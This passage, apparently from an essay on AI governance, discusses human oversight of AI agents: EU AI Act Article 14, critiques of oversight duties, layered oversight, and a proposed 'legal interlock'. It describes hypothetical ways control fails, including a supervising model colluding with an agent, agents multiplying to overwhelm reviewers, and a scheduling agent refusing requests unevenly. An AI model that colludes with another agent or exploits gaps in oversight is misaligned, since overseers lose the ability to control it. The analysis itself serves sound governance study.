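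The criminals then ask for £900 at a time. The rule doesn't cover these transfers, although her reason for it still applies. If the fraud model recognises the pattern and holds these transfers too, the supervisors together serve her purpose better than the rule alone. But customers complain when the bank holds their money. If the nightly reviewer treats complaints as signs of false alarms, it will gradually teach the fraud model to let the transfers through. Each part would then work as its designers intended, but the whole system would no longer protect the customers. Testing each supervisor separately could easily miss this.

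The tracing condition requires someone who understands the system well enough to take responsibility for the result, so a name on an organisation chart isn't enough. One engineer may understand the limiting device and another the fraud model, while only the head of payments knows why the rule exists. If none of them knows what the nightly reviewer does with complaints, nobody meets the requirement. The head of payments needs to know what the models respond to and how they affect one another, but she doesn't have to reproduce their calculations.

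On this account, the head of payments could be in control even without a usable stop button, and having one might not put a clerk in control. Lem's advisers would fail both conditions in the tooth-medicine story because nobody understands the statistical pattern their machine follows. So Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition supports Lem's conclusion in that case, but not his assumption that people must always be able to judge the calculations themselves.

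The definition doesn't specify whose reasons should count. Lem raised a similar question when he wrote that it was unclear whose interests the advisers with the safety brake would represent. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp worries that a machine could respond to a reason that applies to everyone, such as a reason to prevent suffering, without being under any particular person's control. Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons belong to people's roles. The head of payments, for example, has a duty to these customers because of her job. This helps identify who is responsible, but a bank could still have full control of a system that serves the bank at its customers' expense.

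Testing is also difficult. The head of payments can change one rule and observe the effect, but this doesn't show that the system will respond to her reasons in a situation she hasn't tried.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act approaches control mainly through what the human overseer can do. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

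- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

When police or others use AI to identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows some exceptions, including in law enforcement and border control.

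None of this applies yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments now in force moved the start date for high-risk systems in certain listed areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives a start date of August 2028 for systems covered by the EU's existing product-safety laws. Even then, many AI agents may fall outside Article 14 because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, an agent isn't necessarily a high-risk system.

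Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to be able to recompute the system's answers, so it avoids Lem's dilemma. It also sets no limit on how long an intervention may take, so a company could claim to comply by fitting a stop button to a system that does its damage in 20 milliseconds. A regulator could reply that this isn't effective oversight, since the measures must suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy. But the article doesn't give a test for settling the dispute, such as comparing the overseer's latency with the intervention window.

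*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that people must be able to withdraw an agent's permission in the middle of a task, and that doing so must block the agent's next action, so a consent screen at the start isn't enough. Asking for approval more often may not help either, because a question such as "allow this action?" doesn't show people how much authority they are lending. The paper treats the right number of such questions as an unsolved problem.

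*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes pausing only the actions that depend on a pending approval, to reduce delays. An agent organising a conference could wait for permission to pay a deposit on the hall while it continued to invite speakers. The software would have to track which actions depend on which, since printing the hall's address on the invitations before the bank pays the deposit could be a mistake.

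### When oversight protects the system instead

A legal duty to appoint an overseer can make matters worse if the overseer can't do the job. Green criticised such duties in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Governments had adopted algorithms that caused serious injustices, and many of their policies allowed the use of algorithms as long as a person oversaw the final decision. Legislators assumed that the person would catch mistakes but hadn't thoroughly examined whether people could. If they can't, the policy reduces scrutiny of the algorithm without fixing its flaws.

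Suppose a welfare office wants to use a program that wrongly refuses 10 per cent of eligible applicants. Officials would probably reject the program on its own, but they may approve it with a human overseer, expecting her to correct most of the errors. If she catches only a fifth of them, 8 per cent of eligible applicants are still wrongly refused. Green proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that any promised human oversight works, and then submit that case to public review.

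The person Article 14 puts in charge may also take the blame for failures they can't realistically prevent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a warning by the legal scholar Melanie Fink that this person could become a "liability sponge". The company would then have less reason to fix the system, because someone else would answer for the system's mistakes.

In some legal settings, a person has to do more than supervise. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 Australian case about a computer-generated letter. A majority of the court held that the letter didn't record a decision, because a decision requires an authorised officer to go through a mental process and reach a conclusion. If a government relies only on rules set in advance, some of its automatic decisions may therefore have no legal force, however accurate they are.

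### Proposals for layered human oversight

Several proposals from 2026 divide oversight among different people. Gaube and colleagues add compliance oversight as a third layer, alongside real-time and systemic oversight. In a hospital, a compliance officer could use patients' reports to order developers to retrain a diagnostic tool. The officer could do this without knowing how to read a scan, and the radiologist wouldn't need the power to order retraining, but they would need a reliable way to tell each other what they find.

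*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes stopping an action from making an organisation answer for it. Accountability requires a record of who authorised the action and a way for those affected to question it and have the damage repaired. A log that satisfies the developers may be useless to a customer who can't see or understand it. When agents from several organisations work together, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that whoever runs the software coordinating them oversee the whole chain.

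Baum and colleagues focus on what the person in charge should do before an agent starts. She writes a "normative agenda", which states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which values it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must ask for help. After the agent has worked for a while, she inspects what it did and revises the agenda.

Their example is an agent that handles the correspondence of a scientist who leads a research group. Suppose that in one week it declines eight of ten meeting requests from her students and six of 30 from everyone else. It has a good reason each time, because students tend to ask at short notice when her diary is already full. She might have approved each refusal on its own, but she sees from the weekly totals that the agent is declining 80 per cent of her students' requests and only 20 per cent of the others, so she tells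 it to keep some time free for students.

This gives her a form of control that approving each message wouldn't, and she can exercise it at her own pace. It works only if she compares students with other people. If she only counted refusals, she would see 14 out of 40 and might not notice anything wrong. The agent may also do harm before the first inspection, such as by forwarding a confidential manuscript.

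Baum and colleagues argue that the person at the top must answer for what the agent does even if she isn't at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. She must explain and justify herself to the people affected, which is different from accepting blame. This seems fair for someone who chose the agent and wrote its instructions. It would be much less fair to a clerk who inherited both and can't press the stop button in time.

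### Enforcing legal limits at machine speed

Blycha and colleagues propose a system that would enforce such decisions automatically. A registry would link every AI agent to a legally responsible person or company. Contracts and other legal documents, partly written as code, would set out what the agent may do. A *legal interlock* would check each action covered by these documents before it takes effect, and could allow it, deny it, forward it or refer it to a responsible person.

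Wiener warned about machines too fast for people to interrupt. One reply is that the person intervenes earlier, by writing or approving the rules. On this view, the person is like an investor who sets the prices at which a program may buy and sell shares. The program makes the trades without the investor, but it is fair to attribute them to the investor.

Fixed rules can still leave something out. A spending limit and a list of approved customers wouldn't stop an agent from misleading one of those customers about a price. Blycha and colleagues would therefore let an AI model check actions against a standard written in ordinary language. If an action passed the fixed rules but seemed to breach that standard, the interlock would refer it to a person.

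A second model would learn from that person's past decisions. It could refuse an action, restrict the agent or ask for further approval, but it could never permit anything the documents forbid. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable supervisor, because if the model makes a mistake or colludes with the agent, it may fail to add a restriction, but the documents' fixed rules still apply. The model can still do harm by refusing too much, since a company that wrongly stops its agent may break a contract. So the documents would also limit how far the model could restrict the agent.

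Approvals stay with the responsible person, so that person's time limits how much the agents can do. If agents take 10,000 actions a day and the interlock refers 1 per cent of them, the person has 100 to review, which takes five hours at three minutes each. If the agents copy themselves and take ten times as many actions, the reviews take 50 hours a day. Blycha and colleagues would set a maximum rate of referrals. If agents exceeded it, the system would restrict what they may do or require a second approver. The burden of too many referrals would then fall on the owner's business, instead of the reviewer being expected to hurry.

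The owner could also cancel the authority of an agent and any agents working under it. Other companies' interlocks would then block deals with those agents, but only after receiving notice of the cancellation. Under common law, an owner may still have to honour deals with people who didn't know that the agent had lost its authority. If the agent makes 1,000 deals a second and the notice takes half a second to reach the other companies, it could make 500 more deals in that time.

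Blycha and colleagues haven't yet measured how much harm their system would prevent, though they plan to do so with simulations. They also accept that the system can't ensure the responsible person thinks carefully about each referral. It would record every approval under that person's name, which would make careless approvals easier to trace but wouldn't give the person more time or better evidence.

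A reviewer's carelessness could also become part of the rules. If the person always approves a certain kind of action, the learning model can propose a rule that allows it without asking. The person has to approve that rule only once. A tired reviewer who has approved 500 such actions without reading them may well approve the rule without reading it, and the interlock would then apply it at machine speed.
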